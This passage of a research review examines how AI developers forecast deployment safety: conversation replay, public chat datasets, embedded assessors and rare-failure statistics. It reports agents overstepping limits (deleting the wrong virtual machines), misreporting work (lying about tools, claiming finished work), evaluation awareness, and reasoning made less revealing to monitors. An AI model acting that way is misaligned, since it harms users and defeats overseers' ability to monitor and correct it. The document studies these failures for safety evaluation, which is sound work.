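Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, the simulator writes what the command would have returned. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, saw the real and simulated endings of each task and tried to pick the real one. If it can't tell them apart, it should pick the simulated ending half the time.

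With no extra help, the simulated ending won only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator four things:

- the original record of the task, so that an identical command gets an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands safely
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

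Each addition helped, and together they raised the figure to 49.5%. GPT-5.4 also replayed its own tasks as a check, and OpenAI reports that the rates of misbehaviour were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This check matters more than the judge's opinion, because a convincing tool result can still be wrong in a way that changes what the agent does next.

Later results have fallen short of that near-perfect figure. The simulated ending won 42% of the time in the GPT-5.6 report and 42.6% in the GPT-6 Astra report, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. A sharper judge may be catching flaws that GPT-5.4 missed. Newer agents may also stray further from the original agent's path, which leaves the simulator with less to copy. OpenAI doesn't say which explanation is right, and each would require a different fix.

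### Forecasts in later safety reports

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) used replay for both ChatGPT and internal coding but called it "still experimental" and warned of significant biases. By July, OpenAI was presenting replay as a validated method. The report on GPT-5.6 forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much forbidden content as GPT-5.5, with two exceptions. Forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

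OpenAI judged the rise too small to matter and released the model. It had compared a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, which is sensible because a bias that affects both mostly cancels out. But it counted a difference as significant if chance would produce it less than one time in ten, without adjusting for the number of categories. With ten categories, about one would count as significant even if nothing had changed. The forecast for mental health deserves extra caution because the forecast for emotional reliance was wrong a few months earlier.

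The July report also shows a weakness in how OpenAI uses the method. A forecast has an advantage over an ordinary test score because anyone can compare it with what happened. But OpenAI had changed its replay software so much since April that it couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts. It promised to do better in future reports. An obvious remedy would be to keep the old software and run it alongside the new version. In *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of OpenAI's measurements can't be compared with earlier ones because its methods have changed.

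One forecast from July received a limited check. The replay of employees' coding tasks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use. In one case, a user had asked the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it deleted three others, possibly along with unsaved work. OpenAI didn't publish the predicted and observed increases side by side, so readers can't verify how closely they match.

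#### GPT-6 Astra

In September, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks to test GPT-6 Astra. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts at this level of severity or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a fall of 53%. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The replay was supposed to avoid evaluation awareness, but Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done.

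OpenAI replies that Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags even after it excluded every task in which either model voiced suspicion. It also argues that the judge's 42.6% is a better guide to realism than a comparison with older models. The first reply helps only if Astra writes down its suspicions. OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra is better than its predecessors at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating details in it. The monitor relies on that reasoning, so part of the fall in flags could reflect misbehaviour that has become harder to see.

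Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found even higher awareness in its own tests of Astra, up to 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. It said that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests weren't substantial evidence either way. Transformer, a news site about AI, argues that awareness and less revealing reasoning are especially worrying together. Neither comment was about deployment simulation, but both apply to it because replay can count only the misbehaviour that a grader recognises.

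### Uses that the old conversations don't contain

A forecast holds only for the kind of traffic that OpenAI sampled, and this is the limit that matters most for keeping tests current. Williams and colleagues say their results aren't evidence about step changes in what a model can do for people. If a release includes a new feature and people find a new use for it, last month's conversations contain no examples of that use.

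As in the earlier usage-mix example, the new use adds its share of traffic times its own failure rate to the overall rate. Suppose the replay forecasts 10 failures per 100,000 replies, and a new feature brings in a use that makes up 1% of replies and fails 5% of the time. The actual rate will be about 60 per 100,000, six times the forecast, even if the replay predicted failures in existing uses perfectly. OpenAI would find out only when it measured real traffic after release.

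Replay works better for a use that has already begun. Its advantage over a written suite is that it can include a use nobody at OpenAI has noticed. If 0.1% of messages are about stopping an antidepressant without a doctor, a sample of 200,000 includes about 200 of them. But someone still has to grade the replies for the right harm, and none of the 20 categories covers dangerous medical advice. The automated search wouldn't necessarily help, because OpenAI set it to look for new kinds of misaligned behaviour, and a model can give a harmful dosing plan while honestly trying to help.

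OpenAI could close that gap by adding a grader, since the method can measure anything a grader can recognise in a reply. It could also use a classifier to pick out the 200 conversations and replay them separately, so that averaging doesn't hide a failure in a small but dangerous use. Neither step would cover people who start asking only after the new model is released. For them, a developer has to write test cases in advance, release the feature to a small group first and replay that group's conversations, or accept that the first real measurement will come from users. OpenAI also estimates that the rarest behaviour it could expect to measure occurs in about one in 200,000 messages, so a replay of this size can miss rarer failures even in familiar kinds of conversation.

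## How fast does conversation data age, and what can outsiders do with it?

Only OpenAI can replay last month's ChatGPT conversations. Academics, governments and safety organisations must use conversations that people have agreed to make public, and these may be years old. WildChat, the best-known collection, covers April 2023 to May 2024. Users shared these chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

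An outsider could have a new model answer these old conversations, but couldn't tell whether the resulting rates of misbehaviour were right. OpenAI can check, because it also measures how often its models misbehave with real users.

### Replaying WildChat

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models (o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) write a new final reply to each. A grader checked the replies for 19 kinds of unsafe content or misaligned behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the rate of each kind with OpenAI's best estimate from production traffic, which came from at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

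Williams and colleagues report the same experiment for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. If the WildChat forecast is 20 bad replies per 100,000, an error of average size means the real number is about 49 or 8. For the same forecast from recent conversations, it would be about 35 or 11.

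Individual forecasts could be much further off. With all five models, 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The correlation between forecasts and real rates was 0.65, compared with 0.91 for replays of private conversations. A correlation of 0.65 is a loose fit here, because a high correlation is easy to get when the most common misbehaviour is thousands of times as frequent as the rarest.

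WildChat also gave some idea of which models behave better. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models within each category by their WildChat rates and by their real rates. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, which is far better than chance over 18 categories. But when Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, their predictions were right only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could reasonably use WildChat to judge whether a new model is safer across many categories, but not whether it has become less likely to do one specific thing, such as encourage emotional reliance.

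Old conversations can also reveal faults specific to a new model. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking was about as common on WildChat prompts as with its real users, although the people who wrote those prompts had never used that model.

#### What an outsider would be missing

Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's raw reasoning, which helps a grader judge things like whether the model knew it was making something up. When the grader saw only replies and tool calls, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose.

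| Average error for misaligned behaviour | Grader sees the reasoning | Grader doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, three models | 2.5-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Sheahan and Carroll, five models | 3.6-fold | 4.0-fold |

The two rows differ mainly because Sheahan and Carroll added o3 and GPT-5. Williams and colleagues found that the increase in their row wasn't statistically significant. But the error roughly tripled without the reasoning in one category, concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a doubtful answer as certain.

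Outsiders would probably do worse than these figures suggest. OpenAI ran the WildChat conversations through the safety systems that surround its models in ChatGPT, but an outsider who sends the conversations to a model through the API tests it without all of those systems.

One advantage of public conversations is that anyone can give the same ones to every company's models. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For 11 of the models, they compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

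Such close agreement is surprising because WildChat is mostly ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday chat may reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect everyday faults such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals. They don't know which explanation is right. If newer models do better on both measures, differences in release date alone could also explain much of the agreement.

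The judge may have favoured OpenAI's models, too. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Nobody has compared WildChat rates with real ones for any other company. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat would work as well for other companies, because its conversations came from people using OpenAI's models.

### Is age to blame for the errors?

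The forecasts were worst in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link most closely to agents: lying about tools, calculator hacking, fabricating facts, concealing uncertainty, claiming to have finished work, and promising to work in the background. The errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few very large misses probably account for that figure, rather than typical errors of that size, because the average error for all misaligned behaviour was only 3.6-fold and these six categories make up most of that group.

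Ordinary chats may remain useful for two or three years, while conversations about agents' work go out of date much faster. This is plausible because people's use of assistants has changed most where tools are involved. It is still uncertain, because WildChat and current ChatGPT conversations differ in more than age.

WildChat consists mostly of plain chat, so it contains few requests for long tasks with tools. A new sample from a similar service would have the same gap. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Everyone in the dataset had agreed to let strangers read their chats, which probably discouraged some people from raising private problems. The earlier replies in each conversation came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the new models were continuing conversations they would have handled differently from the start.

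Judging by the averages in the table, age may not be the main cause. The average error rose from 2.5-fold to 3.6-fold when o3 and GPT-5 were added, so if these are simple averages, the error for those two must have averaged around fivefold. Yet o3 and GPT-5 are the oldest of the five models, so their users' conversations were closest in time to WildChat's. If age were the main cause, WildChat's error should have been smaller for them than for the other three. This is only a hint, because the two analyses used slightly different lists of categories.

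The good results for ordinary chat don't prove that age is harmless either, since opposite errors could cancel out and make the overall rate look right. Volunteers on a free service might ask for forbidden content more often than today's users, while the old conversations lack some newer ways of asking for it.

A cleaner test would have one model answer conversations from the same product that were one month, six months and a year old. OpenAI has the data to do this. In its closest published result, the change in conversations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold. The GPT-5.2 conversations were six to 15 weeks older than the GPT-5.4 conversations they were compared with. A few months of aging therefore seems to add limited error while the product stays much the same, but nobody has measured the effect of age alone over two or three years.

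Outsiders can still correct for part of the change. Sheahan and Carroll used a plain random sample of WildChat, but an evaluator could sort the conversations by topic and weight each topic by its current share of use:

weight = topic's share of current use ÷ topic's share of the old dataset

Outsiders can reweight old conversations to match the current mix of topics. If health made up 5% of the old conversations and makes up 10% now, each old health conversation would count twice. OpenAI's Signals and the Rutgers panel publish topic shares suitable for this. But reweighting can't add uses missing from the old data, such as work done by agents, and it can't help if people now ask different things within the same topic.

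### Choosing which weeks to sample

Even a developer with all the data has to decide how far back its sample should reach. A long window covers more seasons, while a short, recent one is closer to the conversations the new model will have. Williams and colleagues chose long windows for their forecasts and later suspected this was a mistake.

The analysis compared how much the rate of each kind of misbehaviour varied from week to week while one model was in use with how much it changed when OpenAI replaced that model. In the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. The largest changes, though, came with new models. The analysis covered GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 but not GPT-5.4, whose data spanned only two weeks.

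People's requests may explain some of the variation, but OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions and other settings during these periods. Chance also causes some variation. OpenAI sampled about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. If 10 replies in 100,000 are bad, an average week's sample contains 1.4 bad replies. Even if neither the users nor the model changed, about a quarter of the weeks would have none and nearly a fifth would have three or more.

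With these cautions, Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations would probably give better forecasts. The season matters as well. Their GPT-5.2 conversations ran from December 11 to January 31, which includes the winter break, but they measured GPT-5.4 from March 12 to 26, when most students were back at school.

A large assistant handles far more than 200,000 conversations in a week, so a developer can use only recent conversations and still have a large sample. It could base its main forecast on the last week or two before release and replay a few earlier weeks separately. If one week's conversations gave a self-harm forecast of 4 per 100,000 and another's gave 9, publishing both would be more honest than publishing the average. The developer should also keep measuring for several weeks after release, because an unusual fortnight could make a good forecast look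 bad.

An outsider with only one old dataset can't select recent conversations. That is a strong reason to keep collecting new ones, and researchers have begun to do so without developers' help.

### Opt-in panels and donated conversations

A panel can supply newer conversations than WildChat and follow the same people over time. The Rutgers University panel runs to June 2026 and shows how requests differ by age, hour and season, which a collection of anonymous chats can't show. But everyone in it lives in the United States and uses ChatGPT, and it leaves out people who wouldn't show researchers their conversations.

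The Rutgers researchers control access to the conversations. Anyone can query the project's website, but its answers come from published totals and never include a conversation. This protects the panel's members, but it also prevents outside evaluators from replaying the conversations. The researchers could replay them themselves, though they would need consent that covers sending them to another company's model.

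People can also donate their conversations as they have them. PrompTutor, a browser extension from Carnegie Mellon University, collects chats for research on education. According to Chromeboard, a site that lists Chrome extensions, it supports 10 platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Comparable data on several companies' assistants would be useful because most published usage figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic. But people who install a tool like this are probably more interested in prompting than most users are.

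PrompTutor can collect chats silently or while giving guidance on prompts. A safety researcher would want to keep the two sets of chats separate, because people who receive guidance may write differently. Users decide when collection is on and can ask for their data to be deleted. That is fair to them, but an evaluator can't promise that a test set built from donated chats will stay the same from year to year.

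### Watching the live product through a browser

A browser extension can also record the assistant's actual replies, given with its current instructions, memory and filters, while a replay can only estimate them. *Safety Nudges*, the study of warnings shown during chats, also came from Carnegie Mellon. Its extension read ChatGPT and Claude conversations from the screen, so the researchers didn't need either company's permission.

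The study recorded 6,674 replies to 45 people over two weeks. That is enough to study common faults but not rare ones. At the rates OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4, a sample of that size would contain roughly 14 lies about tools, two cases of encouraging emotional reliance, and most likely no unsafe replies about self-harm.

A larger study looks affordable. Participants received about 150 replies each, so roughly 670 people could supply 100,000 replies in two weeks. The study paid each person up to $100 for completing both weeks, so paying 670 people would cost at most about $67,000. Recruitment would be harder, because only 45 of the 419 people who started the eligibility survey met the requirements, installed the extension and finished both weeks. At that rate, a study of 670 might need more than 6,000 people to start the survey.

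The participants weren't typical users either. All of them lived in the United States, were between 20 and 59 years old, and used chatbots for at least an hour a day on average. Three-quarters asked for personal or life advice at least once a week, which makes the group useful for studying emotional support. But the extension worked only in Chrome on a computer, so it missed anything they asked on a phone. They also knew researchers were collecting their words, so some may have asked their most private questions on another device.

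The grader limits what an extension can find, however many people install it. In *Safety Nudges*, the default grader was a language model from a different company than the chatbot's. On 100 conversations that the researchers had labelled, the grader agreed with them 75% of the time about whether there was any issue, and a second person agreed with them 71% of the time. The grader chose exactly the same categories as the researchers in only 51% of the conversations. That level of agreement may be enough to prompt a user to think again, but not to estimate how often a particular harm occurs.

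The extension also sent the grader at most the last 12 messages. In the Oxford study of distress that emerges gradually, the user gave five cues over 21 messages, so by the end this grader would have received only the last two. Researchers who want to study emotional support this way would need to send much more of the conversation, which costs more and exposes more private text to another company.

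### Assessors who work inside a company

In principle, an outside assessor who works inside a company could see everything that these other methods miss. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026), OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce evaluate AI systems, and Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

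So far, the programme addresses a different problem from the one WildChat leaves open. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the initial assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. This work is important, but it won't show whether OpenAI's test suite still matches what the public asks.

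Transluce comes closest. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, due to start in early December, of how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's staff will be able to read raw reasoning, which the WildChat experiment suggests is especially valuable for judging concealed uncertainty. They will also see unpublished evaluations and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. The published terms don't mention production traffic, and the review doesn't cover emotional support.

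OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for confidential information to be removed from the report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI and keeps editorial control. It will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

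*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September. One principle gives developers time to address findings before publication. That delay is reasonable for a security flaw but makes less sense for a finding that a test no longer reflects what people ask, because nobody could exploit that finding.

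Critics say the programme falls short of what OpenAI promised. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that assessors would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

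The limits on talking to staff can make it harder to keep tests current. Some OpenAI staff knew about the risk of sycophancy before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but no release test measured it. An assessor would have missed the risk by reading only the finished tests, but could have learned of it from the right employee.

A six-week visit also can't track changes in how people use AI assistants. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It too prioritises companies' internal practices, such as how they monitor their own agents. But the same schedule would suit a check on usage, since what people use assistants for can change considerably within a few months.

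Assessors could help other outsiders without showing them private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll want developers to test public datasets against private traffic, as OpenAI did with WildChat. Outsiders currently can't check the real rates OpenAI reported in that comparison. An assessor with access to production traffic could check them, then repeat the comparison with newer donated conversations, including some in which people use agents. The assessor would need to publish only the error for each category, and outside researchers would then know which of their forecasts to trust.

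## Which dangers does a sample of ordinary use miss?

Even if a developer replayed last week's conversations flawlessly and graded the results without error, it could still miss the worst harms. Some are too rare to turn up in a sample, some begin only after release, and some build up so slowly that no single conversation looks wrong. This is the strongest objection to choosing tests based on real use, because a developer that followed the usage mix closely would spend most of its effort on common, mild failures.

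Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a sample can miss rare failures. They give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in every 10 million conversations. A simulated deployment of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it, but an assistant with 2.5 billion conversations a week would produce about 250 such failures in that time.

### How much a clean result proves

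A test in which nothing goes wrong is some evidence of safety. How much depends on how often an unsafe model would have failed it. Kaur works this out by comparing two possibilities. The model may be a riskier one that gives harmful answers at a rate p₁, or a safer one that gives them at a lower rate p₀. The riskier model gets through n independent prompts without a harmful answer with probability (1 − p₁)ⁿ, and the safer one with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. Dividing the first by the second gives

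likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

The odds after the test that the model is the riskier one equal the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the test gave no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it gave strong evidence of safety.

With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who began with even odds would still put the chance that the model is the riskier one at about 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean answers are enough to halve the odds, and 520 cut them to about a fourteenth. The next table shows how many clean answers Kaur's formula requires when the safer model's rate is half the riskier one's.

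| Riskier model's harm rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a developer that starts from even odds that the model is unsafe needs to cut those odds a hundredfold before releasing it. For a harm rate of 0.01%, that takes nearly the 100,000 prompts that Kaur treats as the practical limit. For much rarer harms, Kaur argues that developers should stop enlarging the test and look for other kinds of evidence.

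Kaur also defends clean results against people who dismiss them. When harm is common, even a result with one failure can be reassuring. If one model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and another 0.5%, a single harmful answer in 520 still suggests that the safer model was tested, because the riskier one would be expected to give about five.

The calculation depends above all on the trials being independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction is

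effective number of prompts = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth only about 153. Kaur calls it a rough approximation to put that number into the likelihood ratio, but clustering always makes a clean result weaker evidence.

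The formula also assumes that the grader recognises the harm, that the model doesn't behave better because it suspects a test, and that the prompts represent the use in question. Replaying real conversations helps with the last two assumptions but doesn't make rare failures easier to detect. If 200,000 replayed conversations contain no failure, the likelihood ratio between failure rates of one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 is 0.37, which is useful evidence. Between rates of one in 10 million and one in 20 million, the ratio is 0.99, so the same result barely helps to distinguish them.

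### Oversampling and correcting for it

A developer can check a larger share of the replies it expects to be harmful, then correct its estimates for the oversampling. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions of deployment simulation. Suppose one million replies include 100 harmful ones, and the developer can carefully check only 10,000. As in a targeted search, a quick classifier picks out 10,000 risky-looking replies, including 80 of the harmful ones. The developer checks 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the other 990,000.

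| Group (invented figures) | Replies | Harmful | Checked | Replies each checked one stands for | Harmful replies found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks risky | 10,000 | 80 | 5,000 | 2 | 40 |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 20 | 5,000 | 198 | 0.1 |

Without a correction, the developer would report about 40 harmful replies in 10,000, which is 40 times the true rate. To correct the figure, the developer multiplies each harmful reply by the number of replies it represents. That gives 40 × 2 = 80 from the first group and, on average, 0.1 × 198 ≈ 20 from the second, for the true total of 100.

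The estimate varies widely between runs, though. In about nine runs out of ten, the developer finds nothing harmful in the second group and estimates about 80. In most of the other runs, it finds one harmful reply there and estimates about 278. The method is therefore precise for harms the classifier recognises but unreliable for the harms it misses, which may include the new ones.

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has used this approach every day for over a year to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that every post keeps some chance of selection, even without a classifier score. If a few heavily weighted posts cause a sudden rise in the estimate, specialists check them before Pinterest accepts the rise as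 real. This check would help with the estimate of 278, and it also guards against the grader's false alarms, which can easily outnumber the real cases when a harm is rare.

#### Rare answers to the same prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on a later try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

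Brute force of this kind is expensive, so Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer:

weight = probability of the answer from the real model ÷ probability of it from the unsafe version

If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the model being tested to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a case. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. In tests using it, the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. A developer that has precisely measured the risk for one wording may therefore still know little about how the model handles that kind of request.

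*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates failure rates of about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled answers. The method shifts a model back towards its state before safety training until failures become common, then calculates how rare they are in the unshifted model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

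Both methods need access to the model's internals or to its full word probabilities, which outsiders don't have for the leading assistants. They also require someone to define the failure first, so they can show how rare a known harm is but can't find unknown ones. The experiments used small models and short tasks, such as completing a piece of code securely.

### Extrapolating to rarer failures

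Another approach is to measure how close a model comes to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, an Anthropic study, estimate each prompt's chance p of producing a harmful answer, even if the model has never actually given one. They convert it into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

For the riskiest prompts, the score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to a much larger number of prompts.

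| Riskiest prompt in every (invented figures) | −ln p | Chance of a harmful answer | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | Forecast |

In this example, −ln p halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. A developer that tested 1,000 prompts might see no harmful answers, but by this forecast, 100,000 prompts will probably include one that produces a harmful answer more than a third of the time.

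When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to tell a remote danger from a likely one, but when the forecast is 1%, the true risk could be as low as 0.1% or as high as 10%. Most of the misuse experiments also measured only the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, although it can word the same dangerous instructions in many ways.

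The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same mix, but a small test can miss a rare and dangerous kind of prompt. In one experiment in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts can't predict how the model will respond to the attacks.

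They also tried the forecast on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst case was too low in all eleven models. An offensive first word is a mild harm, and the largest model had only 32 billion parameters, but being too low every time is a serious fault in a safety forecast.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. They warn that training a model against a risk score can make the score less meaningful, since the model might learn to delay a harmful answer until after the part of the response that the score covers. A developer would need to check such a model with tests that weren't used in training.

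### Deliberate misuse

Attackers make up a tiny share of traffic. Suppose ten people who want help with a weapon each have 50 conversations in a week. That is 500 of the week's 2.5 billion conversations, or one in five million, so a random sample of a million would probably include none of them. Yet one success could do more harm than millions of minor errors in recipes.

Attackers' share of use also changes in response to the model. If a new model becomes better at something attackers want, or someone posts a working jailbreak, attempts can multiply within days. Last month's attackers were probing a model with different weaknesses, so replaying their conversations mostly tests old methods. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts also don't cover attackers who adapt.

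Developers therefore need stress tests, in which experts try to make the model do harm. A skilled expert can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an expert campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable is (1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 0.11. A fixed test would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence if unsafe models did harm in 0.1% of answers and acceptable ones in 0.05%.

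But the success rate against acceptable models matters too. If a second kind of campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failures of that kind provide slightly less evidence than one failure of the first kind. Developers can measure how well a campaign works by trying it on a model they know to be unsafe, but Kaur says they almost never report the result. Each campaign counts as only one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because the expert chooses each prompt after seeing the previous answer.

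#### Do attack benchmarks resemble real use?

Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 or 0.19, depending on the method, but their similarity to the real queries was about 0.06. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore poor evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

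This finding doesn't necessarily mean the benchmarks are flawed, because prompts on a narrow theme will resemble each other more than they resemble a broad mix of questions, and attack prompts are supposed to differ from ordinary ones. Kaur stresses that the comparison doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks match real attacks, since LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use. Measuring that would take a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur doesn't know of one and considers it a higher priority than making the benchmarks bigger. Developers already have such conversations from the accounts they ban, so they could make the comparison privately and publish the result.

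### Harms that build up over many conversations

Some harms build up over many sessions, so a developer could grade every reply separately, correctly pass each one, and still miss them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible interpretation. Over time, though, the assistant keeps confirming the same story and learns which explanations the user accepts, and the user may find it harder to consider other explanations.

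*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, describes a participant who told a companion that talking had brought some relief and, after more conversations, declared lasting love for it. A grader that saw only the first message would reasonably count the interaction as a success.

Ordinary sampling also rarely captures more than one conversation from the same user. If a developer samples one million of 2.5 billion weekly conversations, and a user has five that week, the chance that the sample contains two or more of them is about one in 600,000. To detect a user's dependence on the assistant or a drift in its advice, the developer has to sample people and follow each person's conversations over time. This requires keeping sensitive histories for longer, so Li and colleagues recommend obtaining consent, limiting retention and collecting only the data needed to answer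 the question.

Even a full history can't show whether the assistant caused the change. Someone may become lonelier because they use an assistant more, or use it more because they are lonely. Experiments can distinguish between these explanations, but the results so far are mixed. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one of which lasted three weeks. Sycophantic assistants consistently made people feel good in the moment, but over the three weeks they became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Users would have rated the harmful version higher, as they did with the GPT-4o update.

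*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) cites a study done with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3%, and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. But Li and colleagues note that the updated report of what appears to be the same trial found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on the outcomes it measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned the amount of use, so heavier use may not have been the cause.

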